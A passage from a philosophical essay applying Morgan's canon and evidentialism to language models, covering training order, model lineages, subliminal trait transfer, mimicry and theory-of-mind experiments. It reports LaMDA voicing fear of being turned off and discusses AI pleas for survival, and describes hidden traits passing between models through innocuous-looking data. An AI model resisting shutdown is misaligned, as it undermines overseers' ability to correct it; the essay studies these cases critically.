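Under evidentialism, nobody should endorse an explanation by one cognitive process, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives a reason to prefer it to an explanation by another. Fitzpatrick counts anything relevant as evidence, which could include the animal's brain, relatives and way of life as well as its behaviour. On this rule, nobody should say that Horner's chimpanzees cared about their partners, or that they only liked the noise of the rustling paper, unless the evidence favours that explanation over the other.

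An evidentialist and someone following the restraining canon both refuse to accept the higher explanation when the evidence is equal, so dropping the asymmetry changes less than it might seem to. They disagree when the evidence favours the higher explanation without eliminating the lower one, and in that case the canon is hard to defend.

Evidentialists do lose a quick way to dismiss extravagant ideas. In Steward's example, worker ants carry larvae to safety when something attacks the nest, and researchers have studied in detail how pheromones guide them. Someone might suggest that the ants act out of love for the colony. A follower of the canon can reject this at once, but an evidentialist needs a reason. Steward argues that a creature capable of love should also comfort and touch the loved one, show distress when it dies, and respond to threats more flexibly than ants do. Evidence about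 the neural basis of emotion might also help. If there were no reason to doubt that ants feel love, she would remain agnostic.

Her answer relies on a view of what love involves, which she admits is partly a philosophical question. It also relies on something like her own account of "higher", in which a higher explanation commits us to more abilities. Love implies comforting and grief, so researchers can look for those. The ranking still helps them decide what to look for, though it gives them no reason to favor either explanation in advance.

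The second loss, a correction for bias in weighing evidence, is harder to make up. If people see intentions everywhere, they may overrate the evidence for higher explanations without noticing, and evidentialism does nothing to correct this. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing down what each explanation predicts before they run the experiment, and by having people who don't know the hypotheses score the animals' behaviour. These precautions work against bias toward either higher or lower explanations, so researchers can use them without knowing which way a particular colleague leans.

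Evidentialism is also a rule about what to believe, and people sometimes have to act before they know. Researchers can be agnostic about why rat pups call, but they still have to decide whether to isolate the pups. They need a default for that decision, and the consequences of the two possible errors may be a reason to treat the calls as distress, which is the higher explanation.

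## Can anything replace ancestry in an artificial system?

Knowing about an animal's evolutionary relatives can help researchers explain its behaviour, but a computer has no such relatives. Sober points out that we share ancestors with other people and, further back, with every other organism on earth, but not with computers or any extraterrestrials that evolved independently. Common ancestry therefore gives us no reason to think that a machine that plays chess competently plays the way we do.

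Sober also asks whether the fact that people design computers could fill the gap. Designers build a machine to produce certain behaviour, and he thinks this arguably gives no reason to expect the mechanism behind it to resemble ours. He leaves open the possibility of crediting a computer with mental states, but an observer would have to infer them from what the computer does, without the extra evidence that comes from knowing why humans do the same thing.

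Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, attribute consciousness by default to extraterrestrial species capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals. They assume that such species evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and argue that humans would be inexplicably lucky to be the only conscious ones. Their argument concerns whether these species have any experience at all, and they leave open what kind of cognitive architecture produces the behaviour. An alien could be conscious and still find its way home by a mechanism unlike any of ours. The argument therefore does not replace ancestry in disputes about particular faculties.

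Phylogeny served two purposes in those disputes. On the evolutionary reading, it ranked earlier faculties as lower. In de Waal's argument, it supported an inference from one mind to another, regardless of which faculty was higher. A substitute might serve only one of these purposes. The most promising candidates come from language models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Such a model acquires its abilities in some order, often descends from an earlier model, and learns from human writing.

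### Are abilities learned earlier also lower?

Morgan's 1903 wording includes "development" as well as evolution, so the order in which a system learns its abilities would have some place in his scale. Researchers can observe this order in a language model if its developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints per model. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". A model counted as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

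The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with copying first and multistep arithmetic late. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs of models, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 even between Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more computer code.

In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite task appeared no earlier than the two operations it was built from. It appeared before one of them in 19 cases and before both in 3. If "lower" meant "learned earlier", the composite tasks in those 3 cases would rank below the operations they consist of.

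Perhaps the models could already perform those operations but failed the separate tests of them. If so, the order in which they passed the tests is not the order in which they acquired the abilities. Where a composite task did come after its parts, we had a better reason to call it higher, because we knew before anyone trained a model that it includes them. Liu and colleagues stress that these dependencies come from how they designed the tasks and are not claims about what happens inside a model. They do not discuss Morgan's canon, so using their results to test a scale of faculties goes beyond their paper.

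The order also depends on how we define learning. Suppose a model copies text with 85 per cent accuracy after 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 99 per cent after 500 billion. It translates with 60 per cent accuracy after 200 billion tokens and never improves. With a fixed threshold of 80 per cent, it learns copying but never learns translation. But if learning a task means reaching 90 per cent of the model's own best score, it learns translation by 200 billion tokens, when it may not yet have learned copying. Liu and colleagues found that agreement between models dropped substantially when they used such a relative threshold. They prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model can come close to its own best score without being any good at the task.

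A consistent order of learning still needs an explanation. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that models learn which verbs take objects before they learn finer classes of verbs, and learn relative clauses last. The mixture of text stays the same throughout this training, so changes in the mixture cannot explain the order. But the study leaves open how much of the order comes from how often each pattern appears in the text and how much comes from a bias towards certain abstractions. If frequency explains the order, the patterns learned earlier may just be the ones that are more common in the training data.

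Developers can also change the order of training. Morgan put reason at the top of his scale and thought it depended on language, but *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes training a model on formal derivations before natural language. The order can therefore reflect a developer's decision rather than a fact about the faculties. Training on derivations first does not make logic a lower faculty than conversation, nor does it show that the model reasons.

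The canon ranks processes, while these experiments mostly record when models succeed at tasks. Liu and colleagues did look inside the models, and found that tasks with similar internal representations followed similar learning curves. They could use those similarities to predict much of the learning curve of a held-out composite task. Their predictions became less accurate for every model when they used only simple tasks, which suggests that composite tasks share something that their parts lack. These findings connect learning to internal processes, but similarity is symmetrical, so it cannot establish which of two similar processes is lower.

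Training order can therefore show which of a model's abilities are older, but it gives no independent reason to call those abilities lower. It is more useful for inferences between models. If one model learned copying long before arithmetic, another model trained in a similar way probably did too. The same inference from children to models is much weaker. *Humans and transformer LMs* finds some parallels with theories of how children acquire language, but notes that a model's abstract categories all come from its data and its inductive biases (tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others), while many theories of child language explain children's categories differently.

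### Descent from one model to another

Models have ancestors, but these are other models, not humans. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. The new model starts with its parent's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One model made by IBM had 146 recorded descendants.

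Researchers have also tried to reconstruct these families without using the records. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) compared the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models and used a method from biology to turn the similarities into trees. The trees matched known relationships reasonably well. *LLM DNA* (2025) takes a similar approach and generally recovers lineages such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Its tree suggests that some families change faster than others, so distance on the tree may not consistently measure how much two models have in common.

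These results show that descent affects behaviour. But a family tree built from similarities in behaviour is not independent evidence that two models will behave alike. Inferring from one mind to another is safer if we start with models whose ancestry we already know.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 lineage trees. In the basic design, they fine-tuned one model on mathematical problems and another on summaries, then fine-tuned each again to produce two children, one trained on translation and the other on turning data into text. They tried to recover each model's parent from the probabilities that the models assigned to examples of each task. A child should assign much higher probability than its true parent to examples of just one task, and much higher probability than its grandparent to examples of two.

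With the actual training examples, Ogawa and colleagues' main method picked the right parent 74 per cent of the time. A method based on similar outputs was right 62 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time in most of the trees. With new examples of the same tasks, the main method's accuracy fell to 56 per cent. Traces of what a model's ancestors had learned were especially easy to lose, more so than traces of what the model itself had learned. The expected gain appeared in 22 of 24 comparisons with the training examples, but in only 11 of 24 with new ones. The researchers conclude that they were measuring how well a model fits its training examples, not how competent it is at the task.

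Their experiments bear on Sober's three assumptions, although they do not mention him. A model inherits part of its parent's fit to particular examples, so heritability holds for that much. It is less clear whether it holds equally well for faculties. The weak result with new examples does not show that skill at mathematics disappeared, because a grandchild might still have the skill without giving a higher probability to the exact wording of a new solution.

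The chance assumption fails when a developer copies a model exactly, since the copy is certain to have the same mechanism. This failure is harmless because if we know the mechanism in one copy, we know it in the other, which is the best case for inferring one mind from another.

Screening-off, the assumption that lineages evolve independently after they split, is more often doubtful. Developers can merge two models, which gives the result two parents and turns the tree into a network. They also copy one another's choices. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. The study compared traits listed in the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and intended task, so the finding concerns what developers did, not the models' internal mechanisms.

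Sibling models can resemble each other for reasons other than their shared parent. Suppose two developers, choosing independently, each have an 80 per cent chance of replacing the parent's licence with the same new one. Each child then matches its parent 20 per cent of the time, but the children match each other 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If every developer always switched, all the siblings would match, but not because they shared a parent. Inferring one model's mechanism from its sibling's therefore requires knowing whether their similarity comes from inherited weights or from developers who want the same thing.

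Models can also pass traits sideways, through training data. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered. For example, experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats, collect its answers to unrelated requests, and fine-tune a student on those answers. When asked about animals, the student may then favour cats, even if the training data contained only sequences of numbers.

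Shared ancestry seems to matter in subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a trait can pass from teacher to student as long as they share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* makes the more cautious claim that the effect is most consistent in that case. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student may become more likely to show a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

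Some evidence suggests that an internal state carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies a direction in the teacher's internal activity associated with the liking for cats. When the experimenters added this direction while producing the training data, students trained on that data named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. The students did not acquire the trait when the experimenters removed the direction during data production.

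*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in some of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so it is hard to tell from those results whether the effect depends on LoRA. The trait is also far simpler than a faculty. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that tests of a favourite animal cannot distinguish between a student acquiring the teacher's preference and acquiring only the concept of the animal.

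If researchers find the mechanism one model uses to add numbers, they have some reason to expect the same mechanism in its close relatives, particularly if little training separates them. De Waal argued from shared descent in the same way about apes. But a model's family tree begins with a model trained from scratch, so it doesn't connect models to humans. It also doesn't rank faculties as higher or lower. In the trees that Ogawa and colleagues built, the experimenters chose the order of training, so some models learned translation after mathematics and others learned it after summarising.

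### Human text as a common cause

Sober thinks that things other than kinship can connect two minds. Following Reichenbach, he expects that when two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Ancestry is only one kind of common cause. If influenza is spreading through a town, one resident's illness is evidence about another's, even if they are unrelated. Similarly, if students resemble their teachers, students of the same teacher will resemble each other.

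Writing in 2000, Sober does not consider machines that learn from human writing, but his condition extends naturally to them. People and language models both learn from language, which could make it a common cause of what they do. People also wrote the text that models learn from, so human minds are among the causes of a model's behaviour. Sober's doubt about machines that people merely *design* to behave in certain ways therefore does not settle the case of machines that learn from us.

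Some findings fit this idea. People rely more on consonants than on vowels to recognise words, and *ChatGPT Relies More Heavily on Consonants Than on Vowels to Recognize Words* reports the same bias in a language model. It argues that consonants carry more information about which word is which, so any learner that tracks the patterns in language will come to favour them. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* finds that models can predict brain activity even when trained on an amount of language comparable to what a child experiences. It cautions that comparing a model's training with a child's experience is difficult, partly because a model may go through the same small set of text many times.

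People and models can share a bias without sharing the mechanism behind it. They may have solved the same problem separately, as bats and insects did with flight. The properties of consonants explain why both learners should favour them, but not how either does so. If a model can predict brain activity, that is closer to evidence about mechanism, though two systems can vary together without working in the same way.

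The comparison with students also needs care, because two pupils of the same teacher already have similar brains. When they give the same answer, they may well have reached it in the same way. A child and a parrot who learn "hello" from the same person have much less in common to begin with, so the teaching may give them only the sound in common.

A model can learn a human mechanism from text only if the mechanism affects what people write. One person might work out 47 + 38 by adding the digits and carrying the one. Another might add 50 and 38 and take away 3. If both write down only "85", a model trained on their answers would come out the same whichever method they used, so its training gives us no reason to infer that it adds as people do. If people write out their steps, the text differs between the two methods, and training on it could make the model more likely to use the method shown.

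Sober's condition implies that human minds are evidence about a model's mechanism only if humans' having that mechanism made the model more likely to have it, though Sober does not draw this inference himself. Training on human text meets this condition better for some processes than for others. People often write down the steps of a proof, but not how they recognise a face. Even written steps are not conclusive evidence, because a model might learn to write them but reach its answer by a different process.

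So human text can sometimes replace ancestry as support for an inference from our minds to a model's. The inference has to be made separately for each faculty, and the support is usually stronger for what the model does than for how it does it. Human text also gives no basis for ranking faculties. People wrote both the nursery rhymes and the mathematical proofs in a library, but that doesn't make the ability to produce one lower than the ability to produce the other.

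### What imitation does to the evidence

Learning from people also creates a problem that does not arise with animals. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which the language model LaMDA produced statements about "a very deep fear of being turned off". He came to believe that it could feel. Andrews and the philosopher Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay republished by YFile (2023), arguing that such statements are evidence of feeling in humans but not in a system that can draw on a vast number of human descriptions of fear. They call this the gaming problem and add that it requires no intention to deceive.

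An example with invented numbers shows how imitation weakens the evidence. Suppose we start by giving a system a 10 per cent chance of fearing being switched off, and that a system with this fear would plead for its life 95 per cent of the time. If one without the fear would plead only 1 per cent of the time, a plea raises the chance of fear to about 91 per cent. But if one without the fear has learned to plead from human writing, and would do so 90 per cent of the time, a plea raises the chance only to about 10.5 per cent. Andrews and Birch say that a marker open to gaming loses its evidential value, though strictly a plea loses all of its value only if it is equally likely with and without the fear.

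The problem also affects nonverbal behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors, which responds to pressure with facial expressions of pain. Such an expression is good evidence of pain in a human, but in the robot it shows only that the designers connected a pressure sensor to a face. Octopuses and crabs have not learned from human data which behaviour people find persuasive, so there is no reason to suspect that an octopus nursing a wound is copying a human patient. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch says that inferring feelings in animals is reasonable when they have nervous systems quite like ours and evolved as we did.

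Schwitzgebel and Pober explain more exactly when imitation has this effect. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their colouring. On the standard account, viceroy butterflies evolved similar colouring because the resemblance puts predators off, not because viceroys are poisonous themselves. Similarly, the makers of a toy that plays the word "hello" chose the sound because children take it as a greeting, although the toy has no intention to greet anyone.

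They argue that language models are mimics in the same sense, because the first and longest stage of their training rewards only matching human text. If people had written the same text in a different world, training would have produced the same model. A child who learns the word for a new object also imitates adults, but normally says the word because they understand what it refers to.

The argument removes a reason to credit a model with a faculty, but gives no reason to deny that the model has it. A viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch, could turn out to be poisonous too. Likewise, Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a model might imitate people successfully by acquiring internal states like theirs. This becomes more plausible as the imitation becomes more demanding. For example, having a long-term memory is the obvious way to behave for years as if one had it.

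They also acknowledge that later stages of training can reward a model for correct answers and achieving goals, which makes it less of a pure mimic. This suggests that the argument is weaker for some behaviours than for others, though they do not put it this way. A plea for life closely resembles many passages that people have written, but a model that solves a problem nobody has solved before cannot be repeating somebody's solution. Its success is better evidence of some capacity for solving problems, although it does not show that the capacity works as ours does.

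*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that sceptics apply a double standard. They demand to inspect the insides of a machine that behaves like a person in almost every respect before they credit it with a mind, but they never demand this of other people. Sober's argument answers the objection, because common ancestry gives us evidence about other people's insides without inspection. We lack that evidence for a machine, so asking for a replacement is not a double standard. The objection does succeed against anyone who treats imitation as proof that the machine has no mind.

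Andrews and Birch would replace behavioural markers with features of a system's architecture that it cannot pick up from human text. They propose finding these features by comparing animals. If feeling evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in insects and crustaceans, then any distinctive feature of processing that all three share may be necessary for feeling, much as the repeated evolution of lenses shows how much they matter for sight. Researchers could then look for that feature in a machine. They would still use phylogeny to work out which animals count as independent cases, but the machine would not need a place on the evolutionary tree. Three cases would be weak evidence, as Andrews and Birch admit, and if feeling evolved only once, there would be no independent cases to compare.

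## Which readings can still rank explanations of an artificial system?

Psychologists often use a story about two girls to test whether children understand other minds. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket. Language models can give that answer too, and we can ask, as Morgan did about Tony and the latch, whether a lower process could have produced it.

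A ranking by descent doesn't apply, because the model and the child share no ancestor. The sophistication, dependence and default readings don't involve descent, so they might still apply.

### Three explanations of one answer

The explanation most people would call lowest refers only to surface patterns in text. Stories like Sally's are common in training data, so a model might have learned that when someone leaves and an object moves, the right answer is the place mentioned first.

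A model might instead track who saw what. It would record that Sally saw the marble go into the basket but didn't see it being moved, and it would answer with the last place she saw it. It could do this without representing her beliefs, just as a chimpanzee could track whether a rival has a clear line of sight to the food without any idea of what the rival knows.

The highest explanation is that the model represents Sally's belief. Such a representation could also help it predict what Sally would say, what would surprise her and how Anne might mislead her. The representation should still work if Sally's mistake came from a lie or a bad guess.

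All three explanations predict the same answer to the original story. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes whether models reach the same answers as people from whether they use the same kind of computation. Researchers who have only the answers must vary the stories until the explanations predict different answers.

### Varying the story

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an early dispute about such variations. For a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains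 chocolate. When the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to them.

One reply is that a model that learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag, so it might have understood beliefs but not transparency. Asking it whether the person could see the popcorn would help to show whether it failed to understand transparency or beliefs.

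Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used a more systematic control in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. Each of their 192 passages describes one character putting an object somewhere and another character moving it. In half of the passages, the first character is present for the move, so a model that always names the original place gets those wrong. The passages also vary which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with public weights and recorded which place each model assigned a higher probability as the next word.

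Only 14 of the 41 models reliably took account of whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5 per cent and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. The results show that many models have been trained on a great deal of text without learning to handle these stories, but the sample left out the leading commercial models, so the results may not hold for the best systems.

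Models also leaned towards the original place more when a passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". People often say "thinks" when they doubt what someone thinks, so a learner could pick up this bias from word use alone. Human participants had the same bias, near the middle of the models' range. Surface patterns could therefore explain part of what people do in this test, though in these models they did not fully account for people's sensitivity to who had seen the move.

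In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether models can use what they work out about other minds. The model plays on a team of two in a game where characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. At the end of each scenario, one player must name the contents of a certain container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can pass, or it can take a half-point penalty to tell someone what a container holds or to ask someone. It should tell a teammate who missed a change in the contents, but pass if the teammate already knows.

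Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched people on tasks about other players' knowledge. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little consistent effect on the successful models, but adding changes in what somebody knew made them less accurate. A model that relied on surface patterns should have no particular trouble with those changes. The result therefore favours tracking over surface patterns, but it doesn't distinguish tracking from representing beliefs.

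### Inside the models

Researchers can also copy part of a model's internal activity while it processes one story and insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes in a predictable way, they learn what that activity was doing. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, with stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

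Suppose the right answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the other. When the researchers copied activity from the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the original story. The copied activity therefore worked more like an instruction to look up the drink in a certain position, and did not encode the word "tea". The model looked up the drink in that position in the original story. When the researchers copied activity from later layers, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already looked up the word.

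In another experiment, a story states that Bob cannot observe Carla, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes about Carla's container. Replacing the model's activity on that sentence with its activity from a version in which Bob can observe her made it name the drink instead. This is direct evidence that the model tracks who can see what and uses that information, though Prakash and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of conscious reasoning.

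Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether the machinery language models use for this task is specific to beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. After she drives off, its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. A matching story replaces Alice's belief with a photograph of the truck taken before the move. Both the belief and the photograph are out of date. A third version uses a short computer program. If the program copies a list, later changes to the original leave the copy out of date, but if it only gives the list a second name, the changes show up under both names.

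They examined all 1,920 attention heads in the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads in the middle layers responded to whether a record had diverged from the world, and later heads retrieved the answer. The pattern of heads that mattered for divergence was very similar across the three settings. The correlation was 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

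The researchers then measured how activity in 22 of the divergence heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date records, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference measured on belief stories shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 20.9 units on its internal scale, the one measured on photographs by 23.2, and the one measured on code by 15.6. Transfer in other directions was weaker. On questions about code, for example, the difference measured on belief stories had only 36 per cent of the effect of the one measured on code.

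This is hard to reconcile with a memorised ending for stories like Sally's, since a Python program contains no such story. It also contrasts with the usual account of the human brain, in which one region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates and two models, and they do not rule out further machinery specific to beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) reports separate "belief heads" for personal and attributed beliefs in a different family of models, and confirms their roles by disabling them. That study concerned how models separate beliefs from facts about the world, so it does not contradict the food-truck result.

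### Is a general mechanism a lower one?

Sahin and colleagues' finding suggests that the model answers questions about Alice with a general check for out-of-date records. By the criterion that Buckner borrows from Sober, a mechanism that handles beliefs, photographs and code ranks above one that handles only beliefs, because it can do more. The finding therefore does not clearly support the lower explanation, although a sceptic might read it that way.

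Ranked by content, however, a thought about what a photograph shows is first-order, because a photograph is part of the world, while a thought about what Alice believes is second-order. If the same heads contribute to both thoughts, this ranking places one process at two levels.

Even the ranking of surface patterns below tracking becomes less clear as sceptics defend explanations based on surface patterns. "Name the first place" is a cruder rule than "name the last place she saw it". But a sceptic who wants to explain the new results by a learned template needs one that fits stories, photographs and programs. Sahin and colleagues note that such a template would have to be quite abstract, and it might then be hard to distinguish from a general rule about records. The concept of association broadened in much the same way as its defenders used it to explain more behaviour.

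Strategic games offer a clearer scale. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play repeatedly against a computer. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the simplest model of the employee, the employee repeats choices that were rewarded. In a more complex model, the employee predicts the employer's behavior from past choices. In the most complex, the employee also allows for how their own choices will change what the employer expects. The researchers compared these models by a score that, like Akaike's, estimates how well each would predict new choices, so the highest explanation can score best, as it did for the human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to its opponent and outperformed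 people.

This scale works because the experimenters defined each step in advance for one game. But it describes choices better than the processes behind them. Asking Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict its opponent's choice before each move raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. So a higher score doesn't necessarily come from understanding the opponent better.

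### Learning from errors

There seems to be a quick argument for calling all of these processes low. Language models learn by correcting errors in their predictions, and according to most current theories, so do animals in conditioning experiments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* notes that both supporters and opponents have treated neural networks as a form of associationism.

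Training a language model closely resembles how an animal learns that a light signals a shock, because in both the change depends on the outcome minus the prediction. Suppose a model assigns "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.3 after the words "Sally looks in the". If the next word is "basket", training pushes the score for "basket" up in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the score for "box" down in proportion to 0.3.

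In the simple model of conditioning, though, the error changes the strength of a link between a cue and an outcome. In a language model, a procedure called backpropagation carries the error back through many layers and adjusts connections between units that need not individually represent anything. The rule describes how the connections change but doesn't specify what the finished network computes.

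*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers call such a network "model-free" because its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves.

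Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the network's activity at each square of the grid. The classifiers could predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, the predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. In one case the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

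This weakens an inference Morgan made about Tony. He took the dog's slow, fumbling progress as a sign that the result was a habit. The Sokoban network needed 250 million steps of practice, yet by the end it was planning. Slow learning by trial and error may be evidence of habit in a terrier, if we know enough about how terriers learn, but how a system learns does not by itself show what kind of process it has learned.

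### Abilities without their supposed prerequisites

Uneven abilities in models provide a test of the dependence reading. If a model has the supposedly higher faculty but lacks its prerequisite, then the higher faculty does not depend on the lower one in models, even if it does in people.

Ackerman's results are very uneven. The table gives average percentage scores for models that had at least some success at the game and had to respond without writing out any reasoning. In the middle column, the scenario lists what each player knows or believes. In the last column, the model answers a question instead of choosing a move.

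| What the model has to work out | Choosing a move | Choosing a move from a list of who knows what | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it lacks information itself | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Whether a teammate knows about a change | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false (in the last column, what the false belief is) | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

Chance performance on the moves is 50 per cent. The models could nearly always identify what a mistaken teammate believed, but they were poor at accounting for what might have changed while they themselves were out of the room.

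Morgan held that we can interpret other minds only by way of our own. These scores suggest that models, at least, don't need to recognise ignorance in themselves to attribute it to others. The same may be true of children, since Ackerman cites evidence that they recognise this sort of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

The table also reverses an order that Morgan assumed. He thought an animal copes with a relation in practice before it can attend to or describe that relation. These models could describe a false belief more reliably than they could act on it. One common mistake was telling a teammate something the teammate already believed, which might be a failure to hold back rather than to understand.

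A low score does not prove that a faculty is missing. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks rather than separate letters, so their mistake may be more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Similarly, the models in Ackerman's game might treat a description as complete because storytellers usually mention the events that matter. Some models reached human levels on the self-knowledge task when they could write out their reasoning first.

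Other requirements look safer. A system couldn't represent Alice's belief that the truck is on Elm Avenue without some way of representing trucks and places. Tracking also ranks below belief in these stories, because working out Alice's belief from what she saw requires keeping track of what she saw. This order is only partial. It leaves out surface patterns, since a model could track events without relying on them.

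Experiments on a model's internals can also reveal causal dependence. When Sahin and colleagues removed the signal for an out-of-date record just before the layers that fetch the answer, the later heads attended more to the truck's current location than to the old one. Fetching Alice's answer therefore depends at least partly on that signal. This establishes an order without appeal to ancestry, but only among the parts of one mechanism. The signal may be part of how the model represents a belief, in which case the two explanations are not rivals.

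### Does training explain the belief away?

Many sceptics argue that we don't need to mention beliefs to explain the model's behaviour, because it was trained to predict the next word on data that contained plenty of false-belief stories. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if the explanation from training competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation.

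They doubt that the two usually compete. Predicting the next word is a very general task that includes many narrower ones. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might have to reason, and training to predict words may have taught it how. Similarly, describing the model as multiplying matrices doesn't necessarily rule out describing it as having beliefs. A sceptic who accepts both a physiological and a psychological explanation of why people go to work has to explain why the two kinds conflict in the machine.

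Explaining a model's answers by its training to predict words is shorter than explaining them by theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. But Grzankowski and colleagues object that the training explanation fits every answer a model could give and so predicts none in particular. Theory of mind at least predicts success on other tasks that need this ability. Sceptics might answer that they predict failure when the story changes, but that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model relies on surface patterns. Training to predict words is compatible both with relying on surface patterns and with having beliefs.

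Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some explanations from training do compete with explanations that attribute mental states, for example when a model trained on people's reports of conscious experience produces similar reports. They are therefore more willing to say that models have beliefs, on an undemanding account of belief, than that models have experiences.

A sceptic can reply that explanations from training are sometimes very informative. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that Thomas McCoy and colleagues derived from the task of predicting words. They expected models to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if its frequency is irrelevant to the question. When GPT-4, by now an old model, had to count letters, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent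 if it was 29. We would not predict that gap from an ability to count.

This shows that training can have effects that a mental explanation does not predict, but not that the ability is absent. People also make mistakes when a familiar answer comes to mind too quickly. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

The sceptic does better to propose a specific mechanism than to appeal vaguely to training. Suppose the sceptic says that the model answers questions about Alice, photographs and lists in the same way, by checking whether a record is out of date. This explanation correctly predicts that activity from a computer program can change an answer about Alice. It also predicts that the model will succeed on other problems about out-of-date records, but not necessarily at judging what people want or intend. By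 Grzankowski and colleagues' own standard, this is a better explanation than a general theory of mind, because it predicts more and fits the uneven results.

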